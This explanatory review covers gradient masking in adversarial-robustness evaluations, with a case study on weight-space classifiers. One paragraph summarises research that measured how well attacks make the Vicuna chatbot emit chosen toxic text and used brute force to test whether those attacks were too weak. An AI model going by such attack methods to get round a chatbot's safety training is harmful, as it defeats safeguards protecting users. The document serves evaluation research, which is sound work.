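Defense-GAN replaces each handwritten digit with the closest image that a generator network G can produce. The attacker looks for a code z such that G(z) resembles the original digit but the classifier gets it wrong. Athalye and colleagues found that such images exist, and a perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged because the generator can already produce them. The real defence searches for the closest image by gradient descent, but it often landed on a different one, which spoiled the attack. The researchers'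 BPDA attack succeeded on 45% of the digits, and Defense-GAN was the one defence that their survey counted as only partially broken. Its remaining 55% accuracy came from errors in the search, which a better version of the defence would remove.

Sometimes the true gradient is usable but takes too much memory to compute. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it over dozens of steps with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. To avoid storing all the steps, its designers approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards. They reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

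*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) used checkpointing instead. Its attack saves only the image and the noise at each step, then recomputes the steps one at a time during the backward pass. This takes longer but gives the exact gradient. Accuracy fell to 45.7%, though the two attacks also differed in other ways, so the gradient may not explain the whole drop. *ADBM* (2024) points out that an earlier attack with checkpointing had still overestimated DiffPure's robustness because it used too few steps or random draws.

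### A solver that stops too early

A deep equilibrium model applies a single layer, f, over and over instead of passing the input x through a stack of different layers. Its output is a state z* that the layer leaves unchanged, so z* = f(z*, x). A solver searches for this state by making repeated guesses.

An attacker doesn't need to send the gradient back through all those guesses. Implicit differentiation takes the derivative of the equation itself, which in one dimension gives

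dz*/dx = (∂f/∂x) / (1 − ∂f/∂z)

If f(z, x) = z/2 + x, the solution is z* = 2x. The formula gives 1/(1 − 1/2) = 2, which is correct however the solver found z*.

But the formula is valid only at a solution. If the solver starts from zero and stops after two steps, it returns 1.5x, whose slope is 1.5, while the formula still gives 2. The sign is correct in this example, but in a network with thousands of dimensions, the formula can give a gradient that points in the wrong direction.

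In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) adversarially trained a deep equilibrium model on CIFAR-10 with a solver that took only eight steps. The solver never came near a solution, since at every step, applying the layer once more would have changed the state by more than 75% of its size. The model's accuracy rose from 78.2% on unaltered images to 80.0% under a ten-step PGD attack and 80.1% under a 1,000-step attack.

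Yang and colleagues then computed the gradient by unrolling. They applied the layer a few more times to the solver's last state and backpropagated through those extra steps. Accuracy dropped to 37%, and the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 6%. The adversarial training had used the same faulty formula, so the model had presumably been trained on perturbations that did little harm.

The remedy is to make sure the solver converges, which Yang and colleagues did either by allowing more steps or by using unrolled gradients during training. A model trained with unrolled gradients kept 47% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, close to the 48.5% that an ordinary adversarially trained network of similar size kept under AutoAttack.

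Even if the solver would converge, a defender can mask the gradient by deliberately stopping it early and classifying the intermediate state. One model defended this way appeared to keep 75% accuracy under PGD, but the attack was using the gradient of the final state. When the attack used estimated gradients for the intermediate states, accuracy fell to 12%. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) later introduced a version with exact gradients, which would remove the error in the formula.

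Neural ODEs, networks whose output is the solution of a differential equation, have a similar weakness. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) reports that solvers with adaptive step sizes defended against PGD but not against the Carlini–Wagner attack or an attack that used no gradients.

### Losses that go flat

Masking can occur without any restriction or defence if the classifier is very confident. A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities p that add up to 1. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class, and its gradient is

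(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

If p_y is close to 1, every coefficient in this formula is close to zero. The computer may round them all to exactly zero, and the gradient then gives PGD no direction to step in.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* traces vanishing gradients to rounding in a network that decides whether a voter has filled in a bubble. For one filled bubble, the scores were 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "no mark". The probability of "no mark" was about 10⁻⁴³, which the computer rounded to zero, so the gradient vanished. For a similar-looking bubble with scores of 18.5 and −18.1, the probability was about 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient did not vanish.

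Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect by dividing all of a model's scores by a constant, which leaves its decisions unchanged but makes the probabilities less extreme. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient had been zero at almost every pixel, and dividing the scores alone made PGD work much better.

A more general fix is a loss based directly on the scores, such as the highest wrong score minus the correct one. This margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and it doesn't flatten out as confidence rises. The DLR loss in AutoAttack also divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss.

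One of the ballot networks kept 100% accuracy under cross-entropy attacks even when the attacker could change every pixel by the full 255 levels. With the margin loss, accuracy fell to 0% at that limit and to 50% at 64/255. But at 8/255 it stayed at 100% with either loss. Although the network masked its gradient, it also appeared robust to small changes, at least against these attacks.

### Gradients that point the wrong way

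A gradient can be large and numerically correct and still point away from the adversarial examples. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found this in networks trained on adversarial examples from a single-step attack. This training rewards a network for making that attack fail. The network can do so by becoming robust, or by developing sharp bends in its loss close to each training image, which make the gradient there a poor predictor of the loss further away.

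An ImageNet network trained in this way had a larger average gradient than an ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), so training had not flattened the loss, but the gradient's direction had become less useful. Tramèr and colleagues compared the perturbations from a single-step attack with those from an iterative attack, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the network trained in this way.

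Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made single-step attacks considerably stronger, because it moves the attack out of the region where the loss surface bends. Using gradients from another network also avoids the problem. With perturbations limited to 16/256, a single-step attack computed on the trained network caused errors on 26.6% of images, while one transferred from a separate, undefended network caused errors on 36.3%.

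Even a margin loss can send an attack in the wrong direction, because it combines two scores whose gradients may point in different directions. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) gives an example with a single input value that starts at 0. The correct class's score changes so steeply there that it determines the direction of the combined gradient, and the attack moves the input to +2, where the classifier is still right. The paper's fix, Margin Decomposition, attacks the two scores separately before combining them, so that the steeper one doesn't determine the direction from the start.

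## Tests for gradient masking and what each can show

An attack may fail only because it is weak, so researchers have collected tests that check the attack itself. Most rely on the fact that an attacker who is allowed to do more can never do worse, provided the search for adversarial examples is good. If an attacker with more freedom does worse in the measurements, the search has missed some of these examples.

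In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masking:

- Single-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them.
- Attacks with no limit on ε still fail on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- Raising ε does not raise the attack's success.

Any of these results shows that an evaluation is flawed. Their absence does not establish robustness, and Athalye's team warned that the list might not cover every case, but later papers often treated it as complete. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) presents the opposite results as properties that "indicate sane and un-masked gradients". *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) uses such checks to argue that its defence does not mask gradients.

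### Raising the limit

With no limit on ε, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy must reach zero. Accuracy also cannot rise as ε grows, because each perturbation set contains all the smaller ones.

Some of the networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* appeared to break both rules. The iterative attack that left 16% accuracy at 255/255 was a version of PGD with momentum, run on a convolutional network called ResNet-20. It left the same accuracy at every limit from 4/255 upwards. The table shows accuracy (%) under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, for ResNet-20 and two other classifiers trained on the same images.

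| Classifier and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20, margin loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 45.3 |
| VGG-16, margin loss | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear classifier, either loss | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 0 | 0 |

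Both convolutional networks fail the unlimited-ε test under cross-entropy. ResNet-20 had no robustness at any of these limits. For VGG-16, however, the accuracies measured with the two losses agree to within half a point up to 64/255, so the fault at 255/255 did not distort the results at smaller limits. A failed test therefore shows that the search is faulty, but not how far the reported accuracy is from the true accuracy.

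The linear classifier's accuracy stays at 50% over an eightfold increase in ε because the two classes fail at very different perturbation sizes, not because of gradient masking. At 4/255 the attack already makes every empty bubble register as a mark, while nearly all the filled bubbles stay correctly classified until ε exceeds 32/255. A flat stretch in accuracy is therefore a reason to check each class separately before concluding that gradients are masked.

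A network that masks its gradients can easily pass the unlimited-ε test, because an attack with no limit can succeed with any misclassified image, however far it is from the original. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran PGD without a limit on 25 CIFAR-10 networks, six of which had been flagged in other comparisons as masking their gradients. Accuracy still fell to 0% for five of the six. One of the five used Feature Scatter, a variant of adversarial training. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 67.5% under PGD but only 39.0% under AutoAttack.

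### Single-step against iterative attacks

An iterative attack can reach every perturbation that a single-step attack can, and it can change direction between steps, so it should lower accuracy at least as much. The ballot network that had kept 100% accuracy under iterative cross-entropy attacks at 255/255, another ResNet-20, failed this test. A single-step attack with the same loss and limit reduced its accuracy to 0%.

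Gomes also counts it as a warning when an iterative attack beats a single-step attack by a wide margin. Gomes tested a network trained on single-step attacks with a limit of 16/255. It classified 71.0% of unaltered images correctly, 88.5% under a single-step attack of that size and 0% under PGD. The network formally passes the test because PGD is the stronger attack, but its gradient is a very poor guide for a single step. For a network trained on PGD at 8/255, the gap at that limit was small, with 35.0% accuracy under the single-step attack and 29.5% under PGD.

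Feature Scatter passes both versions of the test, at 71.5% and 67.5%. A small gap can mean that the gradient is reliable, or that it is about equally poor as a guide for both attacks.

### Attacks with and without gradients

A white-box attacker can ignore the gradient and run a transfer or query attack instead. If such an attack beats PGD, the gradient was a poor guide to adversarial examples. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes a model whose gradient masking this comparison reveals, and a simple change that makes the comparison miss it.

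The model consisted of a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. Only the denoiser was trained, on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data. The learning rate was about a millionth, so the denoiser's output stayed almost identical to its input. The whole model was differentiable, with no rounding or other step that would obviously destroy a gradient.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, one such model kept 88% accuracy under 50-step PGD with five restarts, against 91% on unaltered images. The gradient-free Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 1%, and BPDA, which skipped the denoiser in the backward pass, reduced it to 0%. Against an ordinary adversarially trained network of the same type, PGD was stronger than a version that estimated the gradient from queries, as expected, leaving 42% accuracy rather than 53%.

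Boytsov and colleagues then combined three models with denoisers into an ensemble that picks one at random for each prediction. With classifiers that had already been adversarially trained at 2/255, the ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best model on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences by AutoAttack score, had 71.1%. The ensemble's accuracy fell to 18.2% under an attack computed on the classifiers without their denoisers and then transferred to the full ensemble.

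AutoAttack failed because the ensemble's denoisers and its switching between models protected it from different attacks. The denoisers masked the gradients, so accuracy was still 92.4% after the gradient attacks. Square Attack should have exposed this masking, and on a single model with the same training it cut accuracy from 92.4% to 41.0%. Against the ensemble, it cut accuracy only from 92.4% to 90.8%. The loss also changes whenever a different model handles the query, so it was not a reliable guide to which of the attack's changes had helped.

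Randomness alone did not defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov's team built other ensembles from three different types of network, without denoisers, and AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to between 29% and 47%, slightly below their members' average accuracy under PGD. AutoAttack's standard version for randomised models would have been even less effective against the denoisers, because it leaves out Square Attack, which the team had added.

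Increasing ε still suggested possible gradient masking. Accuracy fell much more slowly for models with denoisers than for ordinary adversarially trained models, and it did not reach zero even when the attacker could change each pixel across its whole range.

### What a weak transfer attack leaves open

If a transfer attack beats a white-box attack, the white-box search has failed. A white-box attack beating a transfer attack is much less informative, because a transfer attack can fail when the two models make different mistakes.

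Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, rely partly on this reverse inference. They studied EMS-YOLO, an object detector built as a spiking network, whose neurons send on-or-off pulses. Ten-step PGD at 8/255 lowered its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, from 0.528 to 0.042. The detector still reported about 71% as many objects as before, nearly all of them wrong. APGD with 100 steps should have been stronger, but the score under it was slightly higher, at 0.056.

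Kang and Baek acknowledge that this resembles masking but argue that the gradients are informative. Perturbations computed on other detectors had almost no effect on EMS-YOLO, whereas masking typically makes transfer attacks look stronger than white-box ones. They also report that longer attacks removed more detections. They then added a term to PGD that disturbs the neurons' internal voltages, and this term measurably affected EMS-YOLO but not three other spiking detectors.

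The near-total loss of precision shows that the gradients carry useful information, but not that they lead to the worst perturbation. The failed transfers are weak evidence on that point, since EMS-YOLO differs in design from the detectors used to generate the perturbations. The voltage attack did slightly more damage than PGD, lowering precision by 94.4% instead of 92.0%, but it also uses gradients, so it cannot replace a gradient-free check. Kang and Baek left query attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

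The attacks' objective could also explain this result without masking. Both attacks minimised the total confidence of all detections rather than the detector's precision. APGD removed 89% of the detections and PGD only 29%, so APGD was probably better at minimising total confidence. An attack aimed more directly at precision would be a fairer test of whether extra steps do less harm.

### Watching the search itself

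Adding steps and restarts to an attack should eventually stop lowering the model's accuracy. If doubling the steps still lowers it noticeably, the attack had not converged and the earlier accuracy figure was too high. But an attack can also stop improving because it is stuck, as PGD was on the deep equilibrium model with the faulty gradient formula.

Plots of the loss can show why a search gets stuck. Gomes moved images along their initial gradient and recorded the loss. The loss rose quickly and stayed high for an undefended network, and rose much less for a robust one. For a masked network, it rose sharply close to the image and then dropped, so a search that follows the initial gradient can get stuck at a small peak.

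A smooth plot of the loss is weak evidence of robustness because it shows only one or two directions out of thousands. A loss that is flat because of rounding also looks smooth.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks like these into six automatic indicators, most of them with a suggested repair:

- **Unavailable gradients:** the gradient is zero or the computer returns an error. The repair is BPDA.
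- **Unstable predictions:** the loss varies by 10% or more on average among 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001. The repair is to average over random draws.
- **Silent success:** the attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that the model classifies correctly. The repair is to keep the best point.
- **Incomplete optimisation:** the last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. The repair is to use more steps or larger ones.
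- **Transfer failure:** the perturbation fools the substitute used for the attack but not the real model. The attacker needs a better substitute or a different loss.
- **Unconstrained failure:** the attack fails even with no limit on ε. The attacker needs a different loss.

Silent success is a programming error, and Pintor's team found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The last two problems are harder to fix automatically, because the right loss or substitute depends on the defence. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known faults but cannot prove that a program has none.

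### A masked model that passes the checklist

Partial masking is especially hard to detect because it can weaken every gradient attack without changing which attack does best. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found such masking in Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns how much to add. Its designers had reported none of Athalye's five signs.

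Popovic's team adversarially trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Without noise, a network kept 50.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Adding noise to the weights appeared to raise this to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust. On a different type of network with all 1,000 classes, an apparent gain of about four points became a loss of one.

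The noisy networks passed partly because they still had some real robustness, probably from their adversarial training. The noise had also weakened both attacks, so PGD still beat the single-step attack on the first network, reducing accuracy to 60.6% compared with 71.2%.

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist but caution that even this may not catch every case. It would have missed the ensemble with denoisers, which kept over 92% accuracy against averaged gradient attacks.

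### Measuring how much a model masks

The checks so far mostly show only whether a network masks its gradients. Gomes looked for a way to measure how much it does, and tried five measures on the same 25 networks. One was the size of the gradient, another was the error from treating the network as linear, and the other three compared directions.

Two of the comparisons worked best. The first, which Tramèr's team had used in 2017, measures the similarity in direction between the perturbations from a single-step attack and an iterative one (here, ten-step PGD). The second averages the similarity between PGD's perturbations at successive steps, which is low if the attack keeps changing direction.

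At 8/255, the first measure was 0.72 for the network trained on PGD and 0.07 for the one trained on large single-step attacks. Nine published defences scored between 0.65 and 0.77, while Feature Scatter scored 0.48. The measure thus flagged Feature Scatter, which had passed both the unlimited-ε and single-step tests. It also took far less computation than AutoAttack.

A low score, however, suggests masking only when the model also appears robust. An ordinary undefended network scored 0.06, about the same as the worst masked one, but PGD broke it completely. Scores also vary with the type of network, so testers need a robust network of the same type for comparison.

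Gomes also judged the measures by how well they tracked the gap between a model's accuracy under a single-step attack and its accuracy under AutoAttack. A model that defeats both attacks has a small gap, so this benchmark would count it as unmasked. The measures have therefore been shown to work mainly on masking that AutoAttack can already bypass.

### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct test gives the attack a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant adversarial examples in a modified copy of the classifier and check whether the original attack finds them. For each test image x, the procedure is as follows:

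1. Sample random points well inside the perturbation set around x, and others exactly at distance ε.
2. Run all the points through the classifier, stopping before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that gives x and the inner points one label and the points at distance ε another. It must separate the two groups perfectly, or the test skips this image.
4. Attack the new classifier, starting from x.

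Every point at distance ε is now an adversarial example, because it is within the limit and has a different label from x. An attack that finds none is too weak. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the researchers set the pass mark at 0.95.

The test changes only the last layer, so the attack still has to overcome any rounding, noise or other processing in the earlier steps. If that processing erases every difference between the two groups of points, no last layer can separate them and the test does not apply.

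Zimmermann's team ran the test on the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. One of the remaining two was a 2021 defence by Sarkar and colleagues. The attack in its original evaluation scored 0.04, meaning that it missed the planted examples for 96% of the images. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack, so the attack was optimising against a network that kept changing. After Zimmermann's team froze those statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0. The defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

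The other was a defence that tries to detect and reject adversarial examples. Its designers had tested it with an attack that did not account for the detector. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed images away from the label the classifier had predicted rather than the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The planted classifier is always right about x, so the test could not detect this flaw. In the other, an evaluation of Feature Scatter, the test was too easy, since random perturbations alone succeeded on more than 75% of the images.

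The difficulty therefore needs tuning. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version, easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, and then checking that random perturbations succeed much less often. The difficulty depends partly on how close the new decision boundary lies to the planted points. For one defence, moving the boundary closer made two weaker attacks fail more often, while a third still succeeded every time. On the real defence, accuracy had fallen to 32.3% and 8.2% under the weaker attacks and to 0.7% under the third.

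Even a well-tuned test checks the attack on a modified classifier, whose adversarial examples may be easier or harder to find than those of the original.

### Searching every possibility

When the number of possible inputs is small enough, testers can try them all without changing the model. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Existing attacks had looked weak against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic text. When allowed to change up to 30 tokens, the better of two attacks made Vicuna produce the chosen toxic words in at most 8% of cases.

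The attacks had a low success rate on Vicuna. To find out whether the model or the attacks explained this, the researchers tested the attacks on cases with so few possible tokens that brute force could establish whether an adversarial input existed. The attacks often failed even when one did, so their low success rate on Vicuna was not evidence that its training had made it robust.

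## Classifiers that read fitted network weights: the claim and the first attacks

A weight-space classifier takes as input the weights of an implicit neural representation (INR), a small network fitted to each image. The fitting may filter out an adversarial pattern or only hide the gradient, and either effect could make an attack fail.

### From an image to a short vector

For a greyscale image, an INR takes a pixel's row and column and returns a grey level. For a 3D shape, it takes three coordinates and returns whether that point is filled. Fitting adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the image, usually by minimising the squared error over all pixels.

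Some systems fit a separate network to each image and classify all of its weights. These weight vectors are long and also ambiguous, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the image. Dupont, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *From data to functa*, instead used one base network for a whole dataset, so that only a short vector differs between images. Shor and colleagues followed this recipe:

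1. Train the base network on all the training images. It is a SIREN, a network whose neurons apply a sine function.
2. Give each image its own short vector φ, called the modulation vector. A linear map turns φ into shifts that the network adds inside its layers, so changing φ changes the image that the network produces.
3. To encode an image, start with φ at zero and take a few gradient steps that reduce the reconstruction error, changing only φ.
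4. Pass φ to a small classifier.

A few fitting steps are enough because the base network is trained to work with so few. For each batch of images, Dupont's team fitted the vectors in three steps, then adjusted the base network so that the same three steps would give better reconstructions.

The main attraction is efficiency, especially for 3D data. A shape on a 64-by-64-by-64 grid has 262,144 cells. On ten classes of such shapes, Dupont and colleagues reached 93.6% accuracy with a classifier of 83,000 parameters that read only the modulation vectors. A convolutional network with 550,000 parameters, reading the full grid, reached 93.3%. The small classifier trained in under ten minutes on one processor, while the convolutional network took more than an hour on eight.

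Colour photographs are harder for these classifiers. *Weight-Space Mixture-of-Experts for Implicit Neural Representation Classification* (Janik and Byra, 2026) reports state-of-the-art accuracies of 99.06% on MNIST, 90.72% on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and 69.11% on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where ordinary classifiers reach about 95%. Shor's team kept to simple datasets because an attack reveals little about a classifier that is often wrong anyway.

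### The attacker's two-level problem

The attacker changes pixels, but the classifier receives only φ. With C for the classifier and f_φ(p) for the value that the INR returns at pixel p, the attacker's problem is

max L(C(φ(x + δ)), y) over all δ in S

where φ(x + δ) is the vector that minimises Σₚ (f_φ(p) − (x + δ)ₚ)²

The outer problem is the usual search for a harmful perturbation δ, and the inner problem is fitting the network, which determines how much of δ reaches the classifier. In practice, the system runs a fixed number of fitting steps and may stop before reaching the minimum.

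The compression alone offers little protection. Shor and colleagues encoded each 784-pixel image as 512 numbers. If those numbers captured 512 random directions, then by the scaling law for random subspaces an L∞ attacker would keep 512/784, or 65%, of the original reach, equivalent to lowering the perturbation limit from 32/256 to about 21/256. The attacker may keep more, because the directions are not random and the classifier has learned to use them. Any large gain in robustness has to come from how the fitting treats particular patterns.

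### Does fitting drop fine detail?

The proposed mechanism is that fitting acts as a low-pass filter, keeping smooth structure and removing fine adversarial detail. Networks with conventional activations do tend to capture an image's coarse structure first and recover its fine detail only slowly, a tendency called spectral bias (Jayasundara and Patel, 2026, *Implicit Neural Representations*).

Sitzmann (2020), in *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions*, proposed SIREN's sine activations because earlier INRs could not model fine detail. Shor's team cited that work in support of a low-frequency bias, but it is better evidence that a SIREN can reproduce high-frequency patterns. But whether it does so in ten steps, with every weight frozen except a short vector, depends on which patterns the base network learned to produce from ordinary images.

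Short fits lose some detail. On 64 by 64 pixel face photographs that the base network was not trained on, Dupont's team measured a reconstruction quality of 28.0 decibels with 512 numbers per image. That is a typical error of about 10 grey levels per colour value, so the fit misses details as large as an 8-level perturbation. With 1,024 numbers, the typical error fell to about 7 levels. But an average error does not show whether the fit leaves out a particular adversarial pattern. If the fit makes the same error with and without the perturbation, it still preserves the whole perturbation.

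A simplified case shows how early stopping could filter an image. Suppose the INR's output depends linearly on φ, and each gradient step removes a fixed share r of the remaining error in a given pattern. After k steps, the fit has absorbed a share

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

of that pattern. If r is 0.3 for a smooth pattern and 0.01 for a fine one, ten steps absorb 97% of the smooth pattern and 10% of the fine one. An 8-level smooth perturbation reaches the classifier almost intact, while a fine one shrinks to less than one level. An attacker would therefore choose smooth patterns, which have worked well against ordinary image classifiers too.

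The protection also depends on stopping early. After 500 steps, the fit in this example has absorbed 99% of the fine pattern as well. The two reasons Shor's team gave for robustness therefore conflict, because a longer fit makes the gradient harder to compute but lets more of the perturbation through.

If the classifier is linear too, filtering does not mask the gradient. The gradient is small for the fine pattern because the pattern has little effect. It still points to the best available perturbation, so an attack that differentiates through all the fitting steps should do at least as well as any other.

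### Five ways to get a gradient

By the chain rule, the attacker needs two things: the gradient of the loss with respect to φ, which is easy to compute, and the matrix J, which records how each fitted number responds to each pixel. Each fitting step, with step size η, updates J as follows:

Jₖ₊₁ = (I − ηH) Jₖ − ηB

Here I is the identity matrix, H holds the second derivatives of the reconstruction error with respect to φ, and B records how the gradient of that error changes with each pixel. Shor and colleagues built five attacks that obtain or avoid J in different ways:

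- The full attack backpropagates through every fitting step, which gives the exact gradient.
- The truncated attack fits for only five steps and backpropagates through those.
- The segmented attack covers the whole fit in segments of five steps, sending the gradient back through one segment at a time.
- The weight-domain attack searches for harmful changes to φ itself, where the classifier's gradient is directly available, and enforces the limit on the pixels separately.
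- The implicit attack assumes that the fit has reached a minimum, where J no longer changes from step to step. Setting Jₖ₊₁ equal to Jₖ gives J = −H⁻¹B, with no need to store the steps.

As with deep equilibrium models, the implicit formula is wrong if the fit stops early. In the simplified example, the formula assumes that the fit absorbs all of the fine pattern, but ten steps absorb only a tenth of it. The attack may then use its perturbation budget on patterns that barely reach the classifier. Shor's team found that this attack worked best when the fitting used L-BFGS, a more sophisticated optimiser, for up to 20 iterations, so the vector it targets may differ from the one ten ordinary steps would produce.

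The exact gradient through a ten-step fit can easily be computed. On MNIST, each step added about 0.05 gigabytes of memory, or half a gigabyte in all. Some designers of weight-space classifiers already differentiate through the fitting during training. Janik and Byra, for example, backpropagate the classification loss through six fitting steps to improve the starting weights.

### Digits and clothing

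For both image datasets, the base network had ten layers of 256 neurons, and each image got ten fitting steps. Neither the base network nor the classifier was adversarially trained. The attacks ran for 100 iterations under an L∞ limit. The table shows the accuracy (%) that remained under attack.

| Attack | MNIST, 4/256 | MNIST, 32/256 | Fashion-MNIST, 4/256 | Fashion-MNIST, 32/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
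| None | 97.6 | 97.6 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Full | 94.9 | 80.3 | 79.1 | 48.0 |
| Truncated | 94.1 | 70.4 | 77.0 | 37.0 |
| Segmented | 93.9 | 69.8 | 79.0 | 34.1 |
| Weight-domain | 96.5 | 95.7 | 89.1 | 84.8 |
| Implicit | 95.7 | 91.9 | 82.6 | 69.0 |

The strongest attack at 32/256 reduced accuracy to 69.8% on digits and 34.1% on clothing. Both are high for a classifier without adversarial training, and Shor and colleagues took them as evidence of inherent robustness.

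In the same table, the truncated attack did better than the full attack at every limit on both datasets, even though the full attack uses the exact gradient of the real system and the truncated attack uses the gradient of a system that stops fitting halfway. This could not happen if filtering were the whole explanation, as it is in the linear example.

The gap also grew with the perturbation limit. On Fashion-MNIST, the full attack trailed the best other attack by about 2 points at 4/256 and 14 points at 32/256. An exact gradient describes only tiny changes to the input, so the gap would grow this way if the gradient became a poor guide further from the original image. Poorly chosen step sizes could also have weakened the full attack. Either way, the full attack missed many adversarial examples, and accuracy under the segmented attack could be too high for similar reasons.

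The weight-domain attack had almost no effect, and an attack this weak cannot support a claim of robustness. On clothing, it left accuracy unchanged at 4/256 and lowered it by only a tenth of a point at 16/256.

### Three-dimensional shapes

For 3D data, Shor's team used ModelNet10, a set of 4,900 computer-designed objects in ten classes. They converted each object to a 15-by-15-by-15 grid of filled and empty cells and encoded it as 2,048 numbers in 500 fitting steps. The attacker could flip a limited number of cells.

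Flipping a cell is all or nothing, so it provides no gradient. The attack keeps two copies of its perturbation, one with real values and one with those values rounded to "flip" or "don't flip". It computes the gradient using the rounded copy and applies it to the real-valued copy, much as BPDA does.

A classifier that read the grid directly started at about 82% accuracy, which fell roughly exponentially as the number of flips rose. The weight-space classifier started lower, at 73.4%, but fell more slowly:

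| Flipped cells | Truncated | Segmented | Weight-domain | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.9 | 66.3 | 66.0 | 72.2 |
| 40 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| 100 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 55.7 | 65.7 |
| 200 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 41.0 | 61.3 |

The truncated attack lowered accuracy by 6.5 points with its first ten flips and by less than 3 more with the next 90. Shor and colleagues presented this flattening of the curves as a further sign of robustness, but a curve can also flatten because the attack's search is failing. The weight-domain attack shows that this happened here, since it left accuracy 8 points lower than the truncated attack did with 100 flips and 18 points lower with 200.

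The weight-domain attack was the weakest of the five on images and the strongest on shapes at 100 and 200 flips. Because the rankings vary this much, the strongest of a few attacks gives only a loose upper bound on robustness.

Shor's team did not run the full attack on shapes. Each fitting step took 0.17 gigabytes of memory, so 500 steps would have needed 85 gigabytes. They also reported severe vanishing and exploding gradients. Checkpointing would solve the memory problem, since the 500 intermediate vectors contain only about a million numbers, or 4 megabytes, but it would not fix the unstable gradients.

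### Following the perturbation through the network

To support the filtering explanation, Shor and colleagues measured how much each layer's activations differed between original and perturbed digits. With perturbations limited to 32/256, the difference dropped sharply on entering the classifier. Successful attacks produced differences about three times as large as failed ones.

For comparison, they trained an autoencoder on the same digits and a classifier that read its 128-number codes. In this system the difference grew on entering the classifier, and the attack cut accuracy from 98.8% to 11.3%. The autoencoder compresses the image four times as much as the INR does, so compression alone cannot explain the INR's better result. But the autoencoder's encoder is also a short feed-forward network that is easy to differentiate. The comparison therefore changes both how the image is encoded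 and how easy the system is to attack, so it cannot distinguish filtering from gradient masking.

A two-dimensional map of the encoded digits has the same limitation. After the attacks, the autoencoder's codes for different digits were mixed together, while the modulation vectors still formed separate clusters. The vectors came from the full attack, which left accuracy at 80.3% with a limit of 32/256, so most of them should stay in place. These measurements describe only the perturbations that the attacks found. A better attack might find perturbations that the fitting leaves mostly intact.

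### From "inherently robust" to gradient obfuscation

The March 2025 version, a spotlight paper at a workshop on neural network weights, claimed inherent robustness. The text published in 2026 as *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* claims only increased robustness to standard white-box attacks. It attributes that robustness to gradient obfuscation during fitting and describes other kinds of attack that overcome it.

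The journal's entry in an online index of machine-learning papers still shows the old abstract, which includes the words "inherently robust". Anyone who reads only that entry will see a claim that the paper no longer makes.

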